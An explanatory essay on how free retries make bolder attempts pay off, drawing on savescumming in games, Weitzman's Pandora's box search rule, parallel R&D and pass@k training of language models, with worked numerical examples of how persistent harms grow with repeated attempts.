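# How cheap retries change how risky each attempt should be

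## Reloading a saved game: how free retries change the best bet

Most video games let players save their progress and return to it later. This lets them spread a long game over many evenings, but it also lets them gamble without losing. In a game with a casino, a player can save and then bet all their money on black at the roulette table. If the ball lands on black, the money doubles and the player saves again. If it lands on red, the player reloads the earlier save and gets the money back. Players use the term "savescumming" for reloading after a bad result until a good one comes up.

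Free reloads can make a losing bet profitable. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them black, a bet on black loses money on average, and ten wins in a row come up about once in 1,350 tries. A player who bets everything on each spin, saves after every win and reloads after every loss is certain to get the ten wins, in about 21 spins on average, and turns one coin into 1,024.

The policy is the rule or probability distribution that generates every try. An attempt is one draw from the policy, such as a spin in the casino, a sampled reply or a run of an AI agent. The acceptor decides which attempt to keep. In the casino, the acceptor is the player, who sees the result perfectly. In other cases it can be a user, a test suite or a scoring model, which sometimes judges attempts badly. A bold attempt has more widely spread outcomes than a cautious one, and often a lower average.

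A persistent effect is a consequence that remains after the acceptor discards the attempt that caused it. Suppose a bug in the casino game wrecks the player's hard disk on one spin in a hundred. Reloading restores the coins but not the disk. The chance of a wrecked disk is about 63% over 100 spins and about 99% over 460. Tail amplification is this growth of a rare persistent harm into a near-certainty over many attempts.

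Chatbot users can also reload. When a user asks for a reply to be regenerated, the model samples again from the same prompt and conversation. *Response regeneration*, a guide from the web interface design system Cloudscape, compares this to travelling back in time, since the system also removes every message that followed the old reply. Users can also rewind some agents, which are models that edit files and run commands to finish a task. Anthropic says its coding agent Claude Code records a checkpoint at each prompt, from which the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo changes the agent made to files through shell commands, so these are a real example of effects that persist after a reload.

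### Why the bold act wins

Suppose a player must choose between a cautious act that scores 6 for sure and a bold one that scores 10 or 0 with equal chance. The bold act averages 5, so a player with a single try should choose the cautious one.

A player who makes n bold tries and keeps the best result gets 0 only if every try fails. This happens with probability 2^-n, so the expected best result is 10(1 − 2^-n), which is 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375 for one to four tries. The cautious act gives 6 however often the player repeats it, so a single reload is enough to make the bold act the better bet.

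With one reload, the player can do better than 7.5 by gambling first and taking the sure 6 if the gamble fails. That plan yields 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average. Gambling is the better choice while the player can still reload. On the last try, with no earlier result to fall back on, the sure 6 is better because the gamble averages only 5.

Suppose the player already has the 6 in one save file and tries something else in another. A new result below 6 changes nothing, while a result above 6 adds the excess. The value the player keeps, max(6, x), is a convex function of the new result x because it is flat up to 6 and then rises one for one. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over a range of outcomes is at least as large as the function of the average outcome. Spreading the outcomes further apart around the same average can therefore only raise the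 expected maximum or leave it unchanged. In the example, the bold try's wider spread also makes up for its lower average, since it adds 2 on average to the 6 in hand while another cautious try adds nothing.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the same figures in *RSPO* to argue for training language models directly for the best of k answers. One policy is worth 6, while the other averages 5 but has a best of two of 7.5.

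The bold act in the example has a ceiling of 10. Many real quantities have no such ceiling, and for outcomes that follow a normal distribution the expected best of n independent draws is roughly

mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln n)

when n is large. Let a cautious policy have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and a bold policy mean 5 and standard deviation 2. For a hundred draws the formula gives about 9.0 for the cautious policy and 11.1 for the bold one. Exact calculation gives 8.5 and 10.0, so the approximation runs high even at a hundred, and it is no guide at all for two or three draws. (The bold policy actually pulls ahead at the fourth draw.) The formula does get the shape right. The standard deviation, which hardly matters for one draw, carries more and more of the weight as n grows, while each further draw adds less than the one before. To double the multiplier √(2 ln n) one has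 to raise n to the fourth power, which means going from a hundred draws to a hundred million.

### When one try in a hundred does lasting damage

So far we have assumed that a reload erases everything about a lost try. If instead 1% of bold tries, whether they win or lose, cause a loss of 50 that a reload does not undo, the expected lasting loss is 0.5 per try. A player who makes all n tries and keeps the best can then expect 10(1 − 2^-n) − 0.5n. A player who stops at the first win, or after n tries if none wins, can expect 9(1 − 2^-n).

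| Bold tries allowed (n) | Expected best, no lasting harm | Net value, making all n tries | Net value, stopping at the first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 7.25 | 7.875 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 7.375 | 8.438 |
| 5 | 9.688 | 7.188 | 8.719 |
| 6 | 9.844 | 6.844 | 8.859 |
| 7 | 9.922 | 6.422 | 8.930 |
| 8 | 9.961 | 5.961 | 8.965 |

For a player who makes all the tries, the nth try improves the result only if it wins and all the earlier ones lost, so it adds 10/2^n to the expected best. The fourth try adds 0.625 and the fifth 0.3125, while every try adds the same 0.5 in expected harm. The net value therefore peaks at four tries, and at eight it falls below the 6 that the cautious act would have yielded with no risk. The benefit levels off because only the best result counts, but every attempt adds harm, whether or not its result is kept.

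A service that samples eight replies in parallel, or starts eight agents on the same task, makes all eight attempts before anyone looks at one of them. Trying in sequence lets the player stop at the first win. With a limit of n tries, such a player makes 2(1 − 2^-n) on average, which is always less than two, so the expected harm stays below 1. Each further try happens only if all the earlier ones have failed and the player has won nothing. It then adds 5 to the expected winnings and 0.5 to the expected harm, which is why the last column keeps rising towards 9. Parallel tries save time but do more harm, because some of them turn out to have been unnecessary. For eight tries, the expected harm is 4 in parallel and just under 1 in sequence.

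Stopping early works this well only because wins are common. Consider a riskier act that has a 2% chance of yielding 20 and otherwise yields nothing. Its average is only 0.4 per try, yet with unlimited free reloads it is worth 20, more than either of the other two acts. But a win takes fifty tries on average, so if each try carries the same expected harm of 0.5, the total harm is 25 and the act is worth −5. In general, an act with prize G, a chance p of winning and an expected lasting harm c per try is worth G − c/p to a player who continues until the first win. Only the size of the prize matters when c is zero, but any lasting harm makes the odds matter too, and it lowers the value of the riskiest acts most.

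Averages also make the situation look a little better than it is. An expected harm of 4 over eight tries means a 92% chance of no harm and an 8% chance of losing 50 or more. Someone who could not survive a loss of 50 should stop well before the point given in the table.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 Infocom text adventures, scoring benefit as a maximum and harm as a sum. Progress was the highest share of milestones a model reached at any point in its run. Harm was the total over all its actions that annotators had rated as morally harmful within the story. When the researchers let some models run for 800 steps instead of 500, the progress of OpenAI's GPT-5, playing with the official hint booklets, rose from 70.0% to 74.7%, while its harm score rose from 21.8 to 34.7. That is 59% more harm for 60% more steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing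 without hints, gained 2.2 points of progress, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. These results show how a best-so-far score levels off while a running total keeps climbing, but they do not measure tail amplification, because the harms are fictional and the extra steps were mostly further play rather than fresh starts.

### How designers take the retry away

Game designers have worried about free retries for over forty years, because a player who can undo a gamble risks almost nothing. Rogue, the dungeon game that gave the "roguelike" genre its name, became known for permanent death, which means that the player starts again from nothing when the character dies. Glenn Wichman, one of its creators, dislikes the term. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Don't call it permadeath*, he explains the rule with an unidentified potion that may help or hurt. A player who can save, drink, and restore after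 a bad result no longer has a decision to make. He prefers the term "consequence persistence" and points out that the benefits of items in Rogue are as permanent as the damage. Players still got around permanent death by copying the save file elsewhere before their character died.

Limiting players to a single automatic save applies the same principle in a milder form. In XCOM: Enemy Unknown, a Firaxis tactics game in which dead soldiers stay dead, the optional "Ironman" mode overwrites one save file after every action. According to Time, players can't undo a blunder even by switching the machine off, because the game resumes after the blunder.

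XCOM's ordinary mode allows reloading but makes it less useful. Computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, the seed. XCOM stores the seed with the saved game, so a player who reloads and repeats the same moves gets the same hits and misses. Jake Solomon, who led the design, told Time that the aim was to stop people from reloading after a missed shot, and he conceded that there were ways around it. In the example, repeating the same bold act after each of a hundred reloads would give the same result every time, so the expected best stays at 5.

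Players can get around a fixed seed by changing what happens before the shot. PCGamesN describes letting an enemy take a poor shot first to use up the bad number. The critic at PopMatters found that he had to change his tactics with every reload, which is presumably close to what Firaxis wanted. But one player, writing on Game Developer, had assumed that the fixed outcomes were meant to help people like him. He searched for the best order of actions in each turn and lost only two rookies in a whole campaign on the "Classic" difficulty. Designers can prevent some of this searching by fixing more outcomes. According to the manual for LT-maker, a toolkit for making games, one seed also governs how characters improve, so rewinding to before a promotion never yields a better one (*Random Seed Mechanics*).

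Firaxis later restored the retry in the expansion Enemy Within, through an option called "Save Scum" that draws a new seed at every load. The expansion's lead designer told PCGamesN that the option was for people who want to keep shooting until an 80% shot hits. With fresh draws, such a shot hits within two tries 96% of the time. Even a 10% shot, which a careful player would otherwise never take, needs only ten tries on average.

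Other games penalize reloading itself. The A.V. Club's *Would an "Undo" button ruin Slay The Spire 2?* mentions that Mewgenics punishes players who quit and restart to escape a mistake. Nerds Chalk's *Mewgenics Easter Egg Exposed* lists the escalating penalties: a warning, then an affliction that can cancel one cat's actions, then the same affliction for the whole party, and at the fourth offence the loss of control over all battles. These effects are persistent by design. Into the Breach instead permits one full reset of a turn, according to The A.V. Club. Even so, in the worked example the first retry alone raises the value of the bold act from 5 to 7.5, half of everything that unlimited retries could add.

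In *Ascum supreme* (2024), an article in PC Gamer, Nick Pechenin, lead systems designer of the role-playing game Baldur's Gate 3, complains that the word savescumming is "making a sin out of routine player behaviour". He thinks that if reloading gets out of hand, the designer has set a trap and should fix it by making failure interesting enough to keep. He recalls a ruinous succession crisis in Crusader Kings III that he could not bring himself to undo. PC Gamer reports that the lead writer of Baldur's Gate 3 has stated the same ambition for the studio's next game. This remedy still lets players retry, but it makes failure less bad. If the bold act were worth 10 or 4 instead of 10 or 0, it would average 7 on a single try, and a second try would add only 1.5 instead of 2.5, so the player would still have a reason to be bold but less reason to reload.

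### Time and knowledge

Even the cleanest reload has some lasting effects, including the loss of the player's time. The reviewer for Time, who began XCOM by reloading whenever he lost a soldier, admits that this took hours and was repetitive. The critic at PopMatters had to decide how far back he was willing to go, since a squad weakened in one fight may not be defeated until the next. Lost time adds up with each attempt, just as harm does. In the example without lasting harm, a player who reloads until the first win needs one reload on average. If the time lost to each reload is worth c, the bold act is worth 10 − c, and the cautious act is better again once c exceeds 4. Designers raise c when they allow saving only at widely spaced points.

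The other effect is knowledge, which usually helps the player. In the original Slay the Spire, a roguelike card game, a player who quits halfway through a fight and then resumes the run has to begin that fight again, with the same random outcomes in store. As Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AlphaDefect*, the player thereby learns things such as which cards the first turns will bring. This knowledge is the only gain, but it can be large. If the outcome of the bold act is already fixed but unknown, the player can try it, reload, and then take the 10 if it was there or the sure 6 if it was not. The average is 8, the same as the value of one reload with a fresh draw. Further reloads would push the value towards 10 if the draws were fresh but leave it at 8 if they are fixed, so a fixed seed removes only the benefit of reloads after the first. Wichman's potion works the same way, because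 restoring the game undoes the poison but leaves the player knowing which bottle held it.

Chen and colleagues, whose AI system plays the sequel, exclude this advantage from their main results. During play, the system's search resamples the hidden random outcomes instead of reading them. But in training, the system replays fights from saved states with new random outcomes. These practice fights don't count toward any run, but the changes they make to the network remain.

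Some designers deliberately use what players remember from earlier attempts. Short (2013) reviews Save the Date, a game in which a dinner date keeps going wrong and the player has to replay the evening. Certain branches open up new options in later playthroughs. A writer on the blog Magical Time Bean makes a similar point about a very hard role-playing game in which dying erases the last fifteen minutes of progress: "The persistence is not in your save file. It's in your brain."

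Whether a language model can benefit in this way depends on what it can still see after the rewind. Phan and colleagues saved the game after every command and let the models return to any earlier step. After 500 steps, this made a difference of more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for the smaller Grok 3 Mini. Restoring the game left the transcript intact, so a model that had reached a dead end could still read about it. The study compared play with and without the restore command, so it cannot separate the benefit of undoing a mistake from the benefit of remembering it. Anthropic similarly lets developers rewind an agent's files while keeping its conversation intact. A chatbot's regenerate button also removes the old reply from the conversation, so the model tries again without seeing what the user rejected.

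## Choosing which research project to try first

A player who reloads a saved game repeats the same bet, but a research department more often has several different projects. It can try each one once, pays for every one it tries, and uses only the best result. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the order in which such a department should try its projects and when it should stop.

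In his example, the department wants a cheaper way to make a commodity. Two technologies, alpha and omega, might offer one, but nobody knows how much either would save until the department develops it. The interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings if it goes well | 100 (probability 0.5) | 240 (probability 0.2) |
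| Savings otherwise | 55 | 0 |
| Average savings | 77.5 | 48 |
| Present value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Alpha costs less than omega and takes less time. Its savings are higher on average, vary less and have a better worst case. A department that can develop only one technology should choose alpha. But if it can develop one and then decide about the other, it should start with omega.

Suppose it starts with alpha. If alpha saves 100, the department should stop, because going on to omega would bring the value down to 85.8. If alpha saves only 55, going on is worth 56.03, which is slightly better than stopping. The whole plan is worth

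−15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.03)/1.1 = 55.9

If the department starts with omega instead, it stops after a success and turns to alpha after a failure. That plan is worth

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.45)/1.1² = 56.3

The reason is easier to see without discounting. Omega goes first because its success would make alpha unnecessary, while omega is worth trying even after alpha's best result. With 100 already in hand from alpha, omega adds 0.2 × 140 = 28 on average and costs only 20, so a department that starts with alpha always goes on to omega. A department that starts with omega ends up with the same best result but saves alpha's cost of 15 whenever omega succeeds. This happens one time in five, so starting with omega is worth 3 more on average (78 against 75).

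### The reservation price

In the general problem, Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each holds an unknown reward x, and she knows the probabilities of the possible rewards and the cost c of opening the box. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the largest reward she has found.

Weitzman gives each box a single number, its reservation price z. This is the sure reward at which Pandora would be indifferent between stopping with z and opening the box with z to fall back on. Opening the box improves on z only by the amount by which x exceeds it, so without discounting the price solves

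c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where E stands for the average over the possible rewards. With discounting, let β be the present value of one unit received when the contents of the box become known. The equation is then

c = β E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z

The last term is the cost of having to wait for z.

Under Pandora's Rule, Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price. She should stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box that is still closed.

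Without discounting, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z) for alpha, so its price is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so its price is 140. At 10% interest, the prices are 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega, which explains why the two plans came out so close.

The price of a box depends only on that box, so someone with ten projects can calculate ten prices instead of comparing 3.6 million possible orders. Weitzman proves by induction on the number of closed boxes that opening the highest-priced box first has a higher expected value than opening a lower-priced one first.

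### Why bold projects come first

Only rewards above z contribute to the average in the equation, so the price doesn't depend on the distribution of outcomes below z. If alpha's worse outcome were 0 instead of 55, its undiscounted price would still be 70, although the value of developing alpha alone would fall from 62.5 to 35. Omega's price would also stay the same if its failure were a process that loses 1,000, as long as the department was free not to use it. The only reason to open a box now rather than later is that it might contain something good enough to end the search. How bad the other outcomes are can change the value of the whole search, but not the order in which to open the boxes.

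A mean-preserving spread, which moves outcomes further apart without changing their average, can raise the price by improving the top of the distribution. If alpha paid 155 or 0 with equal chance instead of 100 or 55, the average would still be 77.5, but the price would rise from 70 to 125. A spread can never lower the price, for the same reason that a player with a sure 6 in hand gains from a wider gamble. The price stays the same only if the spread doesn't increase the average excess over z, as when all the movement is below z.

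Mandler (2017), in *The pure advantage of risk in production*, proves a similar result for an economy with a safe technology to fall back on. Making an uncertain technology riskier, with the same average productivity, never lowers the expected output the economy can achieve. It strictly raises expected output if the added risk can change which of the two technologies is more productive. He contrasts this with risk in what people already own, such as a harvest, because nobody can decline a bad harvest. He also warns that risky technologies tend to look bad in the statistics, because producers use them little when they turn out badly. Their recorded output is therefore low even when having them available is valuable.

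A project that costs c and pays R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a price of R − c/p. The same formula applies to a player who repeats a bold act until the first win. If two projects have the same cost and the same expected net gain, pR − c, the one less likely to succeed goes first because its prize must be larger. But if every project has the same prize, the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost goes first, so a low chance of success is not an advantage in itself.

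### Harm that remains after a failed project

So far, the only loss from a failed project has been the cost of trying it. Weitzman mentions two other possibilities in a footnote. The cost c can be negative, in which case −c is a gain that Pandora keeps from every box she opens, whichever reward she finally takes. A persistent harm has the opposite sign, so it adds to the cost of opening the box. If the cost is random but independent of everything else, only its average matters, so a 1% chance of a lasting loss of 1,400 counts as an extra cost of 14.

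Weitzman's paper does not calculate what this does to omega, but the answer follows from its formula. If each try at omega has an expected lasting harm of h, omega's undiscounted price is

240 − (20 + h)/0.2 = 140 − 5h

An expected harm of 14 brings the price down to 70, the same as alpha's. The table assumes that alpha is harmless.

| Expected harm per try at omega | Omega's price | Best plan | Value of that plan |
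|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | Omega first, then alpha if omega fails | 78 |
| 10 | 90 | Omega first, then alpha if omega fails | 68 |
| 14 | 70 | Either order | 64 |
| 16 | 60 | Alpha first, then omega only if alpha saves 55 | 63 |
| 20 | 40 | Alpha only | 62.5 |

In the last row, omega would still be worth 8 on its own. But alpha always saves at least 55, and trying omega after alpha would add too little to justify omega's cost and harm. If alpha did the same harm as omega, omega should still be tried first until the expected harm reached about 19.4 per try. Equal harm lowers omega's price more than alpha's because omega has a lower chance of success.

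The footnote's other possibility is an accident that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. If this happens with probability q, then 1 − q takes the place of β. Without any discounting for time, omega's price solves

20 = (1 − q) × 0.2 × (240 − z) − qz

Setting z to 70 gives the accident risk, q, that lowers omega's price to alpha's. The equation becomes 20 = 34 − 104q, so q is about 13.5%, a figure also calculated from the paper's formula. An accident destroys 104 on average, because someone who tries omega with 70 in hand would otherwise end up with 240 a fifth of the time and 70 the rest of the time.

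A 1% risk of such an accident lowers omega's price only from 140 to about 132, while a 1% risk of a lasting loss of 1,400 lowers it to 70. The accident can destroy only what the search has found or could still find, whereas lasting harm to something outside the search has no such limit. The accident also ends the search, so it can happen only once.

In a classic puzzle, a miner with one machine chooses which gold mine to dig next. Each mine yields an amount G of gold, after which the machine breaks down with probability q. A breakdown ends the digging, but the miner keeps the gold already mined. Setting c = −G and the reward to zero gives a price of G/q, so the best mine to dig next is the one with the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. For example, a mine with 3 units of gold and a 2% risk (3/0.02 = 150) should come before one with 10 units and a 10% risk (10/0.10 = 100). That order yields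 12.8 units on average, against 12.7 for the reverse. Because the miner's gains add up, rather than only the best one counting, a more variable amount of gold with the same average would not move a mine up the list.

### What Pandora's Rule assumes

Weitzman warns that the rule depends on his assumptions more than it may seem. He assumes the rewards are independent, so opening one box reveals nothing about another. Pandora opens one box at a time, cannot abandon a project halfway, and can always return to an earlier reward. She collects no reward until she stops searching. No new boxes appear, and she has no binding deadline or limit on how many boxes she may open. She cares only about the average result. She also knows how much each box costs and how long it takes, although independent random variation in the costs or discount factors makes no difference.

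Several departures from these assumptions favor caution. If Pandora may open only one box, alpha is a better choice than omega. Risk aversion moves the best policy towards safer boxes, and a deadline does the same to some extent. If a finished project pays out while the search continues, it can be best to begin with a cheap, safe project that will probably not be the final choice. Weitzman thinks it plausible that, when rewards are correlated, Pandora should favor a box whose contents give her information about the others, but he sees no simple rule for this.

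### Testing several options at once

Parallel testing can be faster, and sometimes cheaper, than relying on a single attempt. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) extends a 1961 example from the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, the design needs another $100 million and 50 months.

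A project with a single prototype is expected to cost $90 million and take 58 months. Building two prototypes at once lowers those figures to $88 million and 50.8 months. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. Building up to three this way, and stopping at the first good one, costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months.

Nelson valued each month of delay at $1 million, which makes three the best number of prototypes to build at once. If each prototype also caused an expected $2 million in lasting harm, the best number would fall to two.

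The best number of parallel tests also depends on the chance of an exceptional result. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich write in *The Best Idea* that most organizations looking for an innovation would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 good ones. In *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, Dahan and Mendelson (2001) model product development as a set of parallel tests from which a firm keeps the most profitable design. They use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many draws. In their model, how cheaper testing affects the number of tests and total spending depends on the scale of the possible profits relative to the cost of a test, and on how quickly very high profits become rare (the shape of the upper tail).

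Comparing three distributions of a design's value, each with an average of 1, shows how much the tail matters. In the first, all values between 0 and 2 are equally likely. The second is exponential, so high values become rare at a steady rate. The third is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x².

| Distribution of values | Best number of tests at 0.01 each | Best number at 0.005 each | Total spending |
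|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13 | 19 | falls from 0.13 to about 0.10 |
| Exponential | 100 | 200 | stays at 1 |
| Power law | about 1,960 | about 7,850 | doubles from about 20 to 39 |

If each test costs 0.01 and has a one in a thousand chance of causing a lasting accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 1.3% for the uniform distribution, 9.5% for the exponential and 86% for the power law. A heavier tail makes more tests worth running and increases the tail amplification. If an accident costs 10, it adds 0.01 to the expected cost of each test. Including this cost reduces the best number of tests from about 1,960 to about 490 in the power-law case, and from about 100 to about 50 in the exponential case.

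Instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance, a researcher can test them one at a time and decide when to stop. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) treat each reply from a language model as a box in the Pandora's box problem. Every box has the same distribution of scores, so the optimal policy, Pandora's Rule, is to keep generating until a reply scores above a single threshold, called the reservation value. The distribution isn't known beforehand, so their algorithm estimates the threshold as replies come in. In their experiments, it matched the scores of generating a fixed number of replies and keeping the best, with 15–35% fewer replies on average.

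### Options taken unseen, and options that cost something to return

Pandora must open a box before she can take its reward. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops this requirement and gives the example of a student choosing between two schools. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Visiting either school reduces the student's payoff by 0.25. The reservation prices are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so under Pandora's Rule the student visits A first.

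A student who may enroll without visiting should visit B first instead. If B is worth 0, the student enrolls at A unseen and saves the cost of a visit. If B is worth 3, the student visits A and picks the better school. This plan is worth 2.625, compared with about 2.56 for visiting A first.

Bad outcomes matter again here, because someone who takes an option unseen cannot reject it after learning that it is poor. Doval therefore gives each box a second number, the backup value b, which solves c = E[max(b − x, 0)], where c is the inspection cost and x is the box's value. It depends on the outcomes below b. A student with a fallback worth less than b should take the school unseen rather than inspect it first. With three schools, the best order can depend on what the first visit reveals. But Pandora's Rule still holds when the boxes differ only in boldness. If all boxes have the same inspection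 cost, and of any two boxes one is a mean-preserving spread of the other, the boldest still goes first.

The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) face it in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* when deciding which AI model should answer a query. In their setting, opening a box means spending resources to get a better estimate of how well a model will do. To simplify the problem, they set aside one model, which they may choose without the better estimate, and apply Pandora's Rule to the others.

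Discarding an option sometimes costs money. In a preliminary draft, *Optimal Search with Costly Returns*, Ertner (2026) considers a shopper who can inspect a phone in a store or order it and try it at home. Ordering makes inspection easier, but the shopper has to pay to return a phone they don't keep. Ertner treats the return cost as part of the cost of inspection, refunded if the shopper keeps the phone.

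The same method works for omega. Suppose that discarding omega's result costs s. The cost of trying omega rises to 20 + s and its prize to 240 + s, so its undiscounted price is

240 + s − (20 + s)/0.2 = 140 − 4s

A return cost of 17.5 would lower omega's price to alpha's, as would an expected harm of 14 on every try. The department discards omega four times in five, so the return cost averages 0.8 × 17.5 = 14 per try.

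When the shopper can choose how to inspect each phone, no simple ranking gives the best policy in general. But if the sequence of phones is fixed, Ertner finds that ordering a phone becomes more attractive relative to visiting the store as the search goes on. This is because fewer alternatives remain, so the shopper is more likely to keep the next phone and less likely to pay to return it.

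## Sampling many answers and keeping one that passes the tests

A language model can write a hundred programs for the same task, and a test suite can pick out one that works. Proof-checking software can do the same for mathematical proofs. Each attempt takes little computing time, and a program that fails its tests does no harm as long as it runs nowhere else. Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers, but we will assume for now that the checker never does.

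An answer that is either right or wrong leaves less room for boldness than a bet with many possible payoffs. On a single problem, a higher chance of success per attempt is better whether the user takes one sample or a hundred. Boldness matters because the same model has to handle many different problems. Suppose a steady model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, while an erratic model has a 30% chance on every problem. With one try per problem, the steady model solves 50% and the erratic model averages 30%. With two tries the erratic model averages 51%, and with ten it averages 97%, while the steady model still solves half.

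### Pass@k and max@k

The erratic model's 97% is its pass@10. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that, for a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when the model has the same chance of success on every problem. For example, a model with a 50% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%.

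An evaluator who doesn't know p has to estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious method is to draw n answers, count the number c that are correct, and put c/n in place of p. This gives too low a figure on average, again because of Jensen's inequality. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a new proof that an estimator from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and others is right on average:

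1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the formula gives the share of groups of k that contain at least one correct answer. If 2 answers out of 16 are correct, 3,003 of the 12,870 groups of eight contain no correct answer, so the estimated pass@8 is 76.7%. The obvious method gives 65.6%. Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator exists for fewer than k samples, so the evaluator needs at least k.

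Some checkers give a score instead of a pass or fail, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The corresponding measure is max@k, the expected best score among k attempts. The evaluator can estimate it in the same way, by averaging the best score over every group of k attempts. For example, the scores 0, 2, 5 and 10 average 4.25. The best scores in the six pairs are 2, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 10, so the estimate of max@2 is 7.

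### Temperature

Users can make a model's attempts riskier without retraining it by raising the temperature. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score z and draws one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities it learned in training. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest tokens, and near zero every attempt comes out the same. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common, both good and bad.

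Suppose solving a problem depends on a single choice. At temperature 1, the model picks the usual method 80% of the time and an unusual method 15% of the time. The remaining 5% is spread evenly over a hundred useless continuations. The usual method works on 70% of problems, and the unusual method works on the other 30%.

| Tries per problem | Solved at T = 0.5 | Solved at T = 1 | Solved at T = 2 |
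|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 81.0% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 94.1% | 86.9% |

The lowest temperature in the table is best for a single try, but temperature 1 is better for three or ten. At temperature 2, 64% of the draws are useless continuations, which is too many even with ten tries. A real answer involves hundreds or thousands of choices, so mistakes build up faster than in this example.

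For any one problem, the best temperature is whichever gives the highest p, regardless of the number of tries. The best setting changes with k only because one temperature has to serve both kinds of problem. With a single try, it is best to favor the common kind, but with ten tries a modest chance on each common problem is enough, so the user can choose a temperature that gives the rarer kind a better chance.

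### Training for the best of k

Raising the temperature makes every choice more random, while training can change only some of the choices. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual aim is to raise the average score, which is pass@1 when answers are scored as right or wrong.

Let w be the model's current chance of solving a given problem. Its pass@k is 1 − (1 − w)^k, and the chain rule gives the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise pass@k fastest:

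∇pass@k = k(1 − w)^(k−1) × ∇w

Ordinary training follows ∇w, the gradient of the chance w that a single attempt is correct. Training for pass@k follows the same direction on each problem but multiplies the weight of each correct answer by k(1 − w)^(k−1). In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng interpret (1 − w)^(k−1) as the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. For a given k, a correct answer is therefore weighted in proportion to the chance that the user would have had no correct answer without it, just as an extra bet in the casino helps only if all the others lose.

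With k = 10, the weight is about 9.1 when the model solves a problem 1% of the time and 0.02 when it solves it half the time. It falls below 1, the weight in ordinary training, once the success rate w passes about 23%. How much the model learns from a problem also depends on how often it samples a correct answer, which is rare on hard problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues write the ordinary update as w(1 − w) times the difference between the average directions for correct and wrong answers. Multiplying w(1 − w) by the new weight gives a rough measure of how much each problem contributes to the update.

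| Chance of success (w) | Weight for k = 10 | Push in ordinary training | Push when training for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.00000001 | 0.09 | less than 0.00000001 |

The push is strongest at w = 1/(k + 1), which is 50% in ordinary training (k = 1) and about 9% when k = 10. A problem that the model never solves gives no push in either case.

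Training for pass@10 therefore does almost nothing to raise a success rate from 50% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues explain that making one answer more likely makes others less likely, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. If the model already succeeds half the time, ten attempts all fail less than once in a thousand, so the probability is more useful on other answers. In their experiments, models trained for a larger k kept a higher entropy, meaning they spread their probability over more varied continuations.

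A cruder way to train for pass@k is to draw groups of k answers and reward every answer in any group that contains a correct one. This also rewards the wrong answers in those groups, which Zhang and colleagues call hitchhiking. The crude method did worse as they raised k from 2 to 8, because larger groups let more wrong answers share the reward. Their method, RSPO, gives correct answers the weight above and wrong answers no weight.

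For graded answers, the weight of an answer with score r depends on how much it improves on the best score M among k − 1 other attempts:

E[max(r − M, 0)]

This is the same expression as in Weitzman's reservation price, with the best of the other attempts in place of z. Suppose a model always takes the sure 6 and never the bold act that pays 10 or 0. With k = 2, a bold attempt would add 2 on average, so training for max@2 makes the bold act more likely, although ordinary training would make it less likely. (If the model were always bold, a cautious attempt would add more than another bold one, so the best policy for this model mixes the two.)

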